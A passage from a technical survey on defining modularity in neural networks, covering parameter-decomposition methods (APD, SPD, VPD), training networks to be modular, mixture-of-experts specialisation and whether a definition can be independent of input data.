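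These results show that the training can find components that meet the three requirements. They are weaker evidence that the requirements capture what people mean by a mechanism, because Braun and colleagues justify treating the columns of $W$ as the true mechanisms by showing that the columns meet the same requirements.

APD was also impractical for larger networks. Each component has as many entries as the network has weights, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the number of weights. The method worked only for a narrow range of settings, and researchers had to choose $k$ without knowing how many mechanisms an input uses.

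### Random ablation instead of gradients

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the long components with smaller pieces. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

$$W^l\approx\sum_c U_c^l\,(V_c^l)^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction of the layer's input, $V_c$, and writes to one direction of its output, $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. A mechanism that has rank greater than one, or that spans several matrices, has to be assembled from subcomponents afterwards.

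SPD also changed how to judge which pieces an input needs. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, so they can be close to zero even for a component whose removal would matter. SPD instead trains small networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g$, a number between 0 and 1, on each input. It then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask,

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If $g$ is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is. If $g$ is 0, the mask may remove it, keep it or leave any fraction of it. Training rewards the masked network for matching the original's output and penalises high values of $g$, so $g$ should be high only where the network can't do without the subcomponent. Nobody has to choose $k$.

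Removing all the unneeded components at once is not enough to test a decomposition. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. In a small version, a network computes $y=2x$ and has ten training inputs. Each input gets its own component with weight 2, and an eleventh component has weight −18, so the total is still 2. Keeping only an input's own component always gives the right output, yet the components have nothing to do with how the network works. Random masks reveal this by keeping a random fraction of each of the other ten components. If those components were really unneeded, the output would stay the same, but the total weight can fall anywhere between −16 and 20.

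SPD matched the known mechanisms more closely than APD did. In the table, "direction" is the average cosine similarity between the columns of $W$ and the best-matching components, and "length" is the average ratio of their lengths. A perfect match scores 1 on both.

| Network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
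| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions, extra identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions, extra identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The identity matrix in the last two rows passes the hidden layer on unchanged. A method that rewards only sparse use could keep splitting this matrix into more specialised pieces. SPD used 2 pieces in the smaller network and 10 in the larger one, in each case the fewest that can add up to the matrix.

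The two methods gave different results for the network with 100 functions. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 pieces, one for each function. APD also split the matrix leading out of them into about 100. SPD split that matrix into 50 pieces and used many of them even when only one input was non-zero, so Bushnaq and colleagues interpret them as a single component of rank 50. They think APD's result was wrong because of a poor choice of $k$. They also say they were originally unsure which result to expect, so the mechanisms in this matrix weren't really known in advance.

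SPD's result also depended on its settings. When the penalty on importance was too large, SPD split the outgoing matrix into roughly one piece per function, much as APD had. The 2026 work attributes most of this splitting to a technical flaw that allowed masks to fall below zero.

### Decomposing a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to transformers, including one layer of GPT-2 small. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices, all but the ones that convert words to activations and back. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

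Random masks rarely include the most damaging combination, so their method, VPD, also uses an adversary to search for masks that change the output as much as possible while leaving the important subcomponents intact. Without this search, they found decompositions in which the worst masks made the model do worse than random guessing.

The quality of the decomposition depends on how much of it one keeps. In the table, the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted equally well.

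| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

So the few subcomponents that VPD marks as important reproduce a noticeably worse model. Bushnaq and colleagues could easily have improved the results in the last two rows by training for them directly, but they point out that a lookup table would score well on such a test.

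The adversary can also still find damaging masks. The average divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25.3 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal. Whether an input "needs" a component therefore depends partly on how hard one looks for a counterexample. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be too strict. If many inactive circuits each add a little noise, an adversary can remove all the noise with one sign and keep the rest, although no single circuit does anything useful. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that people might realistically perform, but admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

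VPD takes a lot of compute for such a small model. Its training used about 13 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a quarter as many as the model's own training. Going by the layer sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues list, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being analysed.

The advantage is that the pieces don't have to follow the architecture's own divisions, such as attention heads. One subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together make the model attend to recent words. Both span several heads, and removing their interaction eliminated this behaviour in every head that showed it. A search for circuits made of whole heads would have split this mechanism up.

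Researchers can also edit a single subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects than the edit. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. They call the example cherry-picked, since the model had several subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

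### Whether there is one right decomposition

A definition that picks out a network's real parts should give the same parts each time. The number of parts was stable for VPD, which always used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents when Bushnaq and colleagues made between half and four times as many available. With transcoders, the sparse replacements for MLP blocks that researchers use in attribution graphs, the number of features used grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

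The parts themselves were less stable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised it only to 0.32. Transcoders with the usual training scored higher, with 0.81 for the kind that replaces one layer at a time, but their scores compare single directions rather than whole rank-one matrices. VPD scored about 0.5 when its directions were compared in the same way.

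Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much this matters. They argue networks are so degenerate that there may be many equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one. That would be acceptable for someone who wants to explain or edit a network, but a definition of modularity would have to either identify what all the good decompositions have in common or allow a network to have several sets of modules.

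### Grouping pieces into modules

Ten thousand rank-one pieces are too small to be modules in the usual sense. VPD comes with a clustering method that again looks for the shortest description. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2k+\alpha\,r_i\big),$$

where $k$ is now the number of groups, $s_i$ is how often group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of rank-one pieces in it. Each time an input needs a group, we have to say which of the $k$ groups it is, which takes $\log_2k$ bits, and then inspect all of its pieces. The setting $\alpha$ determines how much this inspection counts.

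For two single pieces that the network needs equally often, the method merges them if

$$\alpha<\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2k}{2},$$

where $q$ is the chance that an input needs one piece given that it needs the other. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha=1$, it merges pieces whenever $q$ is above 13 per cent. With $\alpha=60$, $q$ has to be above 90 per cent. The size of the modules therefore depends on a number that somebody has to choose. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they didn't tune it carefully, because most subcomponents were easy to interpret by themselves and they rarely needed the groups.

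The rule has a more basic problem that a better choice of $\alpha$ wouldn't solve. It merges pieces based on whether the network uses them together, regardless of whether they communicate. In the earlier example, nine out of ten pictures with a duck also contain a shadow, so $q$ is 0.9 and the rule will merge the duck and shadow detectors for any $\alpha$ up to about 60, even though neither affects the other. The current version can also fail to merge pieces that do work together, because it only counts joint use at the same position in the text. For example, the query and key pieces of an induction head may never be important at the same position.

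### Sparse use and weak interaction

Bushnaq and colleagues call a network "modular" if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, and they assume that typical networks are like this. McDougall's group defined modularity by how parts interact, and a network can have either property without the other.

Suppose a network consists of two halves with no connections between them, and every input uses both halves in full. This network is perfectly modular by the 2022 standard, but $q$ is 1 for any two of its pieces, so the clustering rule merges everything into one component for any value of $\alpha$. APD's requirements give no reason to separate the halves either, because using two components instead of one would leave the total rank the same and double the number of components each input needs. SPD's 50 pieces for the outgoing matrix became a single component by similar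 reasoning.

Conversely, a network might have a hundred specialised components, each needed on one input in a hundred. If they affect the output only through a general copying component needed on every input, they all depend completely on that component, but the clustering rule leaves them separate from it unless $\alpha$ is very small. Something like this may happen in the language model, where the query subcomponent for recent words is important at 96.7 per cent of positions.

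Robustness to ablation does guarantee one kind of independence. If VPD works as intended, changing the pieces that an input doesn't need can't disturb the ones it does. Explanations of single inputs can then be combined, because keeping all the pieces needed for either of two inputs should still give the right output on both. Circuits found separately for each prompt lack this guarantee. But the guarantee covers only how unneeded pieces affect needed ones, not how the needed pieces affect one another.

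Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to measure those effects. For pairs of subcomponents that feed the same MLP block, they multiplied a score for how much the two share neurons by a score for how often both are important and strongly active. Most pairs scored far lower than a subcomponent paired with itself. Many of the high scores were within groups or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The researchers speculate that training for ablation may favour weak interaction, because a subcomponent that interacts with many others is hard to ablate safely. But they call the measure crude, and it gives low scores to pairs that interact strongly but rarely. The second layer had so many interactions that they suspect its decomposition is faulty.

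As definitions, these methods handle reparameterisation better than the normalised cut does, though not perfectly. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes neither the rank of a component nor the effect of removing it, but it does change the penalty that APD uses in place of rank. For example, suppose a component passes only through that neuron and has a singular value of 1 on each side. Multiplying the incoming weights by 100 and dividing the outgoing ones by 100 raises the penalty with $p=1/2$ from 2 to 10.1. Penalising rank also favours mechanisms that fit in one layer, because a mechanism spread over two layers can have a higher total rank than a single-layer one that does the same computation. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a version of the learning coefficient might replace rank.

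Unlike circuits, the decomposition also applies to all inputs at once, but it depends on the training data. This dependence is explicit in VPD, which penalizes each subcomponent according to how often the network needs it. If a subcomponent is fully important at $n$ positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $n\log_2(1+n)$. One subcomponent that is important at 500 positions therefore adds a penalty of about 4,480, while two that are important at 250 each add about 3,990 together. This encourages VPD to separate two unrelated jobs that happen to fit into one rank-one matrix. Changing how often those jobs occur in the data can therefore change where VPD divides the weights, even if the network stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using this dependence by running VPD on a chosen subset of the data, which would take less compute but would recover only the pieces relevant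 to that subset.

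## Networks trained to be modular

Nobody knows the true modules of an ordinary trained network, so when a measure finds none, it could have missed them or the network could have none. Some researchers avoid this problem by training networks on tasks with known parts, or by building separate parts into the network. Others train a network to score well on a measure, then check for the other properties people expect of modules. This also directly tests whether the measure could be a true name, which should keep working under optimisation.

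### Goals that change one part at a time

In 2005 Kashtan and Alon evolved small neural networks by simulated mutation and selection. The networks took input from a "retina" four pixels wide and two high, and had to detect certain patterns in its left and right halves. With the fixed goal "left and right", the evolved networks were not modular. When the goal switched repeatedly between "left and right" and "left or right", Kashtan and Alon reported that the networks evolved a module for each half and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part then had to change at each switch.

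McDougall's group explained why such "modularly varying goals" might favour modules. If the part that has to change holds a tenth of the weights, the search after each switch has a tenth as many dimensions, so the network adapts sooner. But when the group tried to reproduce the experiment, their networks did not become modular under either fixed or varying goals, whatever mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies they used. This wasn't an exact replication, because their method for choosing parents was simpler than the original, but an effect meant to explain modularity throughout biology shouldn't depend on such a detail.

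The group suspected the regular switching. A network that keeps alternating between the same two goals can become tuned to that one switch, and some tangled network may happen to need fewer changes for it than a modular one. They proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with the same subtasks, so that no goal repeats. They also couldn't rule out that their search was unable to find modular solutions. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013) had reported a different cause of modularity on almost the same task. Its networks became modular under a penalty on connections, even though the goal never changed, and they then adapted to a single switch of goals faster than tangled networks did.

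The retina task has obvious parts, but it is hard to say in general what makes a task modular. McDougall's group proposed that a change of goal is modular if there are two networks, one good at each goal, that differ only inside a single module. This definition assumes that we already know what a module is. Even when a task has obvious parts, a network that solves it may be organised differently.

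### Noise and the cost of mixing signals

Gradient descent doesn't reliably find separate modules either. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on a task with four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a different random nonlinear function of one input, so the ideal network has four modules with no connections between them. During training, they added random noise to each activation $h$, with variance $\sigma^2|h|^\alpha$.

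With α = 0, which gives all neurons equally large noise, the networks solved the task without forming modules. Four modules appeared with α = 1, which gives noise like that in biological neurons, and with α = 2. To count the modules, Qian and colleagues scaled every neuron's incoming weights to the same length, compared the input sources of each pair of neurons, and applied spectral clustering to these similarities. They took the number of modules from the position of the largest gap between eigenvalues.

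To explain the result, they calculated how much error the noise adds. In a network with one hidden layer, noise in neuron $j$ reaches output $i$ through the weight $W_{ij}$, so the expected extra squared error is

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^\alpha.$$

With α = 0, this is an ordinary $L_2$ penalty on the weights. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the penalty, so it doesn't discourage mixing signals.

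Suppose a linear network passes on only two numbers, $a$ and $b$. It can give each its own neuron, or use the mixed activations $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ and undo the mixing afterwards. With α = 1, and leaving out the factor σ², the noise penalty is $|a|+|b|$ for separate neurons and $\sqrt2$ times the larger of $|a|$ and $|b|$ for mixed neurons. Mixing therefore raises the penalty by 41 per cent if only one number is non-zero at a time, and lowers it by 29 per cent if the two are always equal in size. So the same noise can favour or discourage modules in networks that compute the same function, depending on which inputs occur together. With α = 2, the penalty is $a^2+b^2$ for both arrangements.

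The experiments on linear networks fit this calculation. Noise with α = 1 produced modules when only one input was non-zero at a time, and noise with α = 2 did not produce them on ordinary inputs. Noise with α = 2 does produce modules in nonlinear networks, but Qian and colleagues could only partly explain why, because the calculation becomes intractable.

They then replaced the noise with a penalty on the sum of $W_{ij}^2h_j^2$ over all layers, which also produced four modules. Dropout, whose noise also grows in proportion to a neuron's activation, produced four modules too. This is another possible reason, besides redundant neurons, why dropout lowered the normalised cut in Filan and colleagues' networks.

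The penalty is easier to exploit than the noise it replaces. If we divide a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100, noise with α = 2 still has the same effect on the output. The penalty on the neuron's outgoing connections also stays the same, but the penalty on its incoming connections falls by a factor of 10,000. A network could therefore reduce most of the penalty without separating its signals, although the networks in these experiments did separate theirs.

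To make the structure harder to find, Qian and colleagues mixed two of the four signals by rotating them through 45 degrees. When the task required mixing before the nonlinear functions, the first layer had three modules and the later layers had four. When it required mixing afterwards, the network kept four separate channels until the final layer. The clustering method thus gave the right answer even when the number of modules differed between layers.

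Its negative results are harder to interpret, because it looks only for groups of neurons. Networks with tanh neurons became less modular by this count than networks with ReLU neurons. Saha and colleagues had found tanh networks in which rotated subspaces dissociated two tasks but no group of neurons did. Some of the networks that Qian and colleagues class as non-modular may also have modules that don't line up with neurons.

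Finding the structure also takes a lot of data. To learn that an output ignores an input, a network has to see what happens when that input changes and the others stay nearly the same. Qian and colleagues estimate that with $D$ inputs this requires about

$$N^*\sim\beta D\left(\frac{L}{\Delta x}\right)^D$$

examples, where $L$ is the range of each input, $\Delta x$ is how close two examples must be for a comparison, and β allows for imprecision. If $\Delta x$ is a fifth of the range, going from two inputs to four multiplies the requirement by 50. Their experiments showed the same exponential growth.

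### Building the modules in

Qian and colleagues tested generalisation on networks built with separate blocks, not on networks that had become modular through noise or a penalty. In one test, they trained networks to compute the function $\exp(-2(x_1^2+x_2^2))$ inside a circle, using only examples where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same sign. A network that processed each input in its own block before combining the results was about as accurate on the unseen half of the circle as on the training half. Networks that were fully connected, either throughout or only in the first layer, did much worse on the unseen half and came close to the correct function only when the training examples covered almost the whole circle.

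However, in two or three of the 20 runs with separate blocks, the network learned a different function. In a simplified version of this solution, the blocks compute $x_1|x_1|$ and $x_2|x_2|$, and the rest of the network takes the absolute value of their sum. The output is correct when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, but at $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=-0.5$ it is 1 instead of 0.37. The two solutions have equally separate blocks and can't be distinguished using the training data, yet their blocks compute different things.

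Building a block into a network doesn't guarantee that the block does the intended computation either. When Qian and colleagues returned to the task with four functions and put three shared layers after the blocks, the shared layers did part of the nonlinear computation if the blocks were one layer deep. Blocks of two or more layers did nearly all of it.

### Training on a clusterability score

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, made a modularity measure part of the training objective. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix $W$ into $k$ clusters and define clusterability as the share of the squared weights that stays inside clusters:

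$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,\mathbb 1[i\text{ and }j\text{ are in the same cluster}]}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

If every weight has the same size and the $k$ clusters are equally large, $C$ is $1/k$. If no connections cross between clusters, $C$ is 1. $C$ uses squared weights to penalise large weights more heavily. It was also designed to be optimised by gradient descent, which rules out measures that require sampling or a discrete search.

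They first looked for clusters in ordinary networks, using spectral clustering on either the weights or the gradients from training. On CIFAR-10, the best two-way split had a $C$ of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. The table gives the scores for Pythia-70M, a small language model, before and after fine-tuning for clusterability:

| Clusters | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
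| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Golechha and colleagues conclude that the clusters in ordinary networks are highly enmeshed, which agrees with the high normalised cuts that Filan and colleagues measured. However, the low values of $C$ could partly come from the clustering algorithm. As published, it clusters the neurons on each side of the matrix separately and has no step for matching the two sets of clusters. A poor match would lower $C$ even if the layer had clear modules.

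For training, they subtract a multiple of $C$ from the usual loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}-\lambda C$$

They assign neighbouring neurons to clusters of equal size, usually four, instead of searching for a good partition, and let training rearrange the computation to fit. Starting from clusters found by the spectral method gave no lasting advantage. Fixing the partition also prevents the single-module problem, since putting every neuron in one cluster would give a perfect $C$ of 1.

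The training did raise $C$. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113 with no connections left between clusters in any of its components, apparently using the same wave-based algorithm as ordinary networks. Golechha and colleagues also made the MLP matrices in GPT-2 more clusterable without reducing its performance, but a Gemma model they fine-tuned on chemistry questions did worse than its unclustered counterpart.

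To find out whether the clusters had separate functions, they ran each network with only one cluster switched on, then with only that cluster switched off. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, and another could recognise ships by itself. But arbitrary clusters in an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma, clusters didn't specialise in particular kinds of chemistry question, with or without the clusterability term.

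The GPT-2 results are inconclusive because the paper explains one chart in two conflicting ways. According to the main text, the chart shows that only one or two of the clustered model's four clusters can predict most examples by themselves, but according to the appendix, it shows the number of clusters that fail, which would mean that three of the four can handle many examples. Golechha and colleagues conclude overall that training for clusterability didn't make clusters more specialised, though the clusters might have specialised in untested subtasks.

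### Does the measure survive optimisation?

A high $C$ doesn't always mean that clusters exchange little. In the small perceptron from the section on clustering, the first layer has squared weights of 1 and 1 inside the modules and 0.25 between them, so $C$ is 0.889. If we divide both weights into $h_1$ by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function, but $C$ for the first layer rises to 0.998. Rescaling can't raise $C$ to 1, because $C$ is a weighted average of each neuron's share of inside weight, and rescaling can only give more influence to neurons whose share is already high. So rescaling can't explain the perfect score of the transformer trained on addition.

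Squaring the weights also understates the combined weight of many weak connections. With four clusters, three-quarters of the connections run between clusters, but in Pythia these account for only 3.4 per cent of the squared weight after fine-tuning. If every weight inside a cluster had one magnitude and every weight between clusters had another, the weights between clusters would be about 11 per cent as large as those inside. Because there are three times as many of them, they would still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight, which is the quantity the normalised cut uses.

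The measure also covers only one matrix at a time, so two clusters can be completely separate in that matrix and still exchange signals in the next layer. Golechha and colleagues note that one could match clusters across layers to build deeper modules. Without separation in later layers, a feature can still be a direction that spans several clusters. Their argument that a clustered layer can represent exponentially fewer distinct features, which would make the features easier to find, therefore doesn't follow unless every later computation that uses the layer also keeps the clusters apart.

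None of this explains why real separation, where training achieved it, should bring specialisation. Two clusters that never communicate could each do half of every task, and would then fail a double dissociation. $C$ is therefore a reasonable measure of separation within a matrix when it is very close to 1, but a poor candidate for the true name of modularity. A true name should bring the other properties that people expect of modules, including that they do different things.

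A more favourable reading is that modules don't need recognisable jobs if they make a network easier to analyse. Golechha and colleagues used the pruning method ACDC to find the circuit behind each CIFAR-10 class. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61 per cent more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. Results on MNIST were similar.

The missing connections between clusters can't account for this by themselves. Golechha and colleagues count 1,024 of them, or 0.4 per cent of the network's 271,424 parameters. A layer of 64 by 64 weights in four equal clusters should have 3,072 missing connections, which is still only 1.1 per cent. A more likely cause is the layer that feeds the clusters. It contains about 97 per cent of the parameters, with 4,096 incoming weights for each neuron. If a class needs only some of the clusters, the search can discard the neurons that feed the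 others, along with their incoming weights.

A circuit 38 per cent smaller helps someone who wants to trace how a network recognises a ship. The reduction is weaker support for the measure itself, because other kinds of training, such as forcing most weights to zero, can also shrink circuits. A useful control would penalise the same number of weights at random positions. If circuits shrank as much, the benefit would come from having fewer strong connections rather than from separating them into clusters.

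### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, set out to produce the specialisation that the clusterability loss had not. They leave the weights unrestricted and divide a layer's neurons into groups that compete for each input. The group with the strongest total activation wins, and the network sets the others to zero. A routing loss, added to the usual one, encourages clear winners and prevents one group from winning every time:

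$$\mathcal L_{\text{route}}=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H\big(q(x_i)\big)-H(\bar q)$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is a list of probabilities for input $x_i$, one for each group, $\bar q$ is the average of these lists over a batch of $B$ inputs, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. With four groups, the loss is zero if every input has probability 1 for the same group, and also if every input has equal probabilities for all four. Its minimum is −1.39, reached when every input has probability 1 for a single group and each group gets a quarter of the inputs. The routing loss doesn't use the class labels.

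On 100 classes from ImageNet, the identity of the winning group carried 0.649 nats of information about an image's class, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network and 0.049 in one trained for clusterability. A nat is about 1.44 bits, and the maximum for four groups is 1.39 nats. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent for the ordinary network. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

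The routing loss rewards information about the input, so a rise in information about the class isn't a fully independent test. Ablation comes closer to one. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won most often on its images, removed one group at a time, and measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Training | Layer | Group's own classes | Other classes | Difference |
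|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Competition | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Clusterability | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Clusterability | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, competition increased the information about classes 18-fold but hardly changed the difference under ablation, and the clusterability loss produced a difference twice as large. In the third layer, competition produced the larger difference. It also divided the classes evenly there, with 23 to 28 per group, whereas one cluster in the clusterability network had 86 of the 100 classes. So competition gives groups a clearer association with classes and a more balanced division of work, but the evidence that it makes them functionally separate is mixed.

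Accuracy fell by only 22 or 27 points, from nearly 60 per cent, which suggests that when the winning group is removed, other groups can perform much of its function. These layers have no biases, so removing the winning group without replacing it would block all signal and reduce accuracy to about 1 per cent.

Rossigneux and Haroun also kept all groups active during training and applied the competition only through the loss. These groups became associated with classes too, but they didn't work well alone. Networks trained with one active group did worse with all groups switched on, with accuracy falling from 59 to 36 per cent when two layers had competing groups. Activating one group at a time prevents the groups from interfering with each other, but it doesn't make them able to run together without interference.

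### Experts in language models

Many large language models have separate parts by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each word or part of a word to a few of them. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that each expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics rather than one broad subject such as medicine or mathematics.

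One study tested whether each expert covers a single topic in gpt-oss-20b, which sends each word to 4 of 32 experts, and OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 8 of 64. The researchers got a list of candidate topics from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe activations as a small number of active features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its use, had a language model describe each feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. They reasoned that if an expert covered one topic, its features should all fall into one group. The features fell into an average of 11.3 groups per expert in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. One expert responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

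One group per expert is too strict a standard, though. If 50 equally common topics each went to exactly 4 of 32 experts, every expert would handle about six topics, and the figure is the same for 8 of 64. The observed numbers are roughly halfway between this even division and random assignment. They rule out experts that each handle a single group, but they fit partial specialisation as well as they fit an arbitrary mix of topics.

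Other researchers have found experts that respond mostly to one language, and small sets of experts whose removal switches a model's refusals on or off. Lasy and colleagues reply that such results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but not what else it does. They suggest two reasons why experts might handle unrelated topics. Topics that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert. Developers also usually train routers to use all experts equally. Because a small batch of text covers few subjects, this training pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts.

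Topics may also be the wrong thing to look for. An expert might apply the same operation to text about spices and to code, and you couldn't identify that single function from a list of its topics. Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. Their evidence is about when the router uses an expert, which doesn't establish what the expert computes.

### From trained modules to ordinary networks

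Networks trained under these pressures show that modular solutions exist for some tasks with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that ordinary training finds them. Qian and colleagues' networks solved a task with four independent parts, but formed separate groups of neurons only with the right kind of noise or penalty. A method that finds no modules in GPT-2 could therefore be correct, even if language consists of separable subtasks.

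A measure that can't find the known modules in these networks is probably flawed, but one that can may still fail on ordinary networks. The training methods here all produce groups of neurons, often with clean boundaries, which are the easiest modules to detect. An ordinary network's modules may instead be directions that don't align with individual neurons, or they may share neurons or contain duplicates.

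Researchers could make the test harder by taking a network whose modules are known and altering it without changing its function. They could rescale its neurons, duplicate some of them, or insert a rotation between two layers and undo it in the weights that follow. A good measure should find the same modules afterwards.

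## Whether a definition can do without a dataset

We might also want a measure to find the same modules when the inputs change instead of the weights. Many of the methods so far explicitly depend on inputs. The interventional formula requires recordings of activity, circuits are defined for a particular set of prompts, and the behavioural loss compares outputs on training data.

### Four meanings of "invariant across inputs"

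People who want a definition that doesn't depend on inputs may want any of four things:

- Researchers can calculate the score from the weights alone, as they can with the n-cut.
- A claim about the network holds for every possible input, for example that module A never affects module B.
- The best partition is the same on every input distribution in a stated class, such as all subsets of the training data with at least 1,000 images.
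- Everyone measures modularity on one agreed distribution, such as the training data. The answers then match because the inputs are fixed, even if other inputs would change them.

A definition can have one of these properties without the others. The n-cut uses only weights, but a low n-cut doesn't guarantee anything about how the network behaves on any input. Even if A and B never affect each other, the best partition can vary between inputs. If B has two halves that interact only on photographs of animals, the best partition may have three modules instead of two on photographs of vehicles.

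No measure of exchanged information can single out the same partition on every distribution. If a distribution contains only one input, no activation varies, so all partitions tie at zero exchange. We therefore have to state which class of distributions we mean.

### Two small examples

Consider a network with two inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-3),\qquad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

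If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the sum $x_1+x_2-3$ never rises above −1, so the second term of $y_1$ is always zero. The network then has two separate parts, one computing $y_1$ from $x_1$ and the other computing $y_2$ from $x_2$. If the inputs range from 0 to 4, the second term is positive whenever they add up to more than 3, and $y_1$ then depends on $x_2$ as well. With independent inputs spread evenly over that range, this happens 72 per cent of the time.

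On inputs between 0 and 1, this network behaves exactly like a simpler one without the second term. A definition based on behaviour over that range must therefore give the same result for both networks, while one that covers inputs up to 4 can distinguish them. Neither definition needs a dataset. We proved that the tracks are separate for every input in the range, using only the weights and the range itself.

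The second example is a part C that copies a bit B. If B is 1 with probability $p$, the exchange is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 1 bit at $p=0.5$, 0.469 bits at $p=0.9$ and 0 bits at $p=1$. The interventional formula gives the same values, because it draws B's replacement signals from B's usual distribution. C copies B in all three cases, and only the frequency of B's signals differs. B can take both values at $p=0.5$ and at $p=0.9$, so we need to know how often the inputs occur as well as which ones are possible.

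### What the examples imply

Any definition based on what a network does has to specify which inputs count. If it measures an average number of bits, it also has to specify how often each input occurs. Counting all possible inputs is legitimate, but then the two tracks in the first example count as interacting, even if the network will never receive an input above 1.

We can avoid frequencies by asking only whether C ever depends on B, or by using the largest exchange that any distribution could produce. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity, and it is 1 bit in the second example. But the capacity is the same whether a signal changes once in a million inputs or all the time. At $p=0.000001$ the average exchange is about 0.00002 bits, but the capacity is still 1 bit. That may suit someone worried about a hidden trigger, but probably not someone describing normal operation. The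 capacity is also infinite for noiseless activations that can take any real value, unless we sort them into ranges.

The best partition doesn't always change when the distribution does. Suppose every connection in a network carries an independent bit, as the one from B to C does. Changing $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 for every bit cuts the exchange across every partition by 53 per cent, so the partition with the least exchange stays the same.

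Nor do they show that a network's function determines how modular it is. Qian and colleagues point out that an output of a non-modular network can receive contributions from irrelevant inputs that cancel exactly. For example, a network could compute

$$y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

with a separate neuron for each term. On every input, it gives the same output as a network that ignores $x_2$. But if we ablate one of the last two neurons, $y_1$ starts to depend on $x_2$. A definition that gave the same score to all networks with the same function would miss this. It should ignore rescaled neurons, but it can't ignore every change of weights that preserves the function.

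### Which inputs to use

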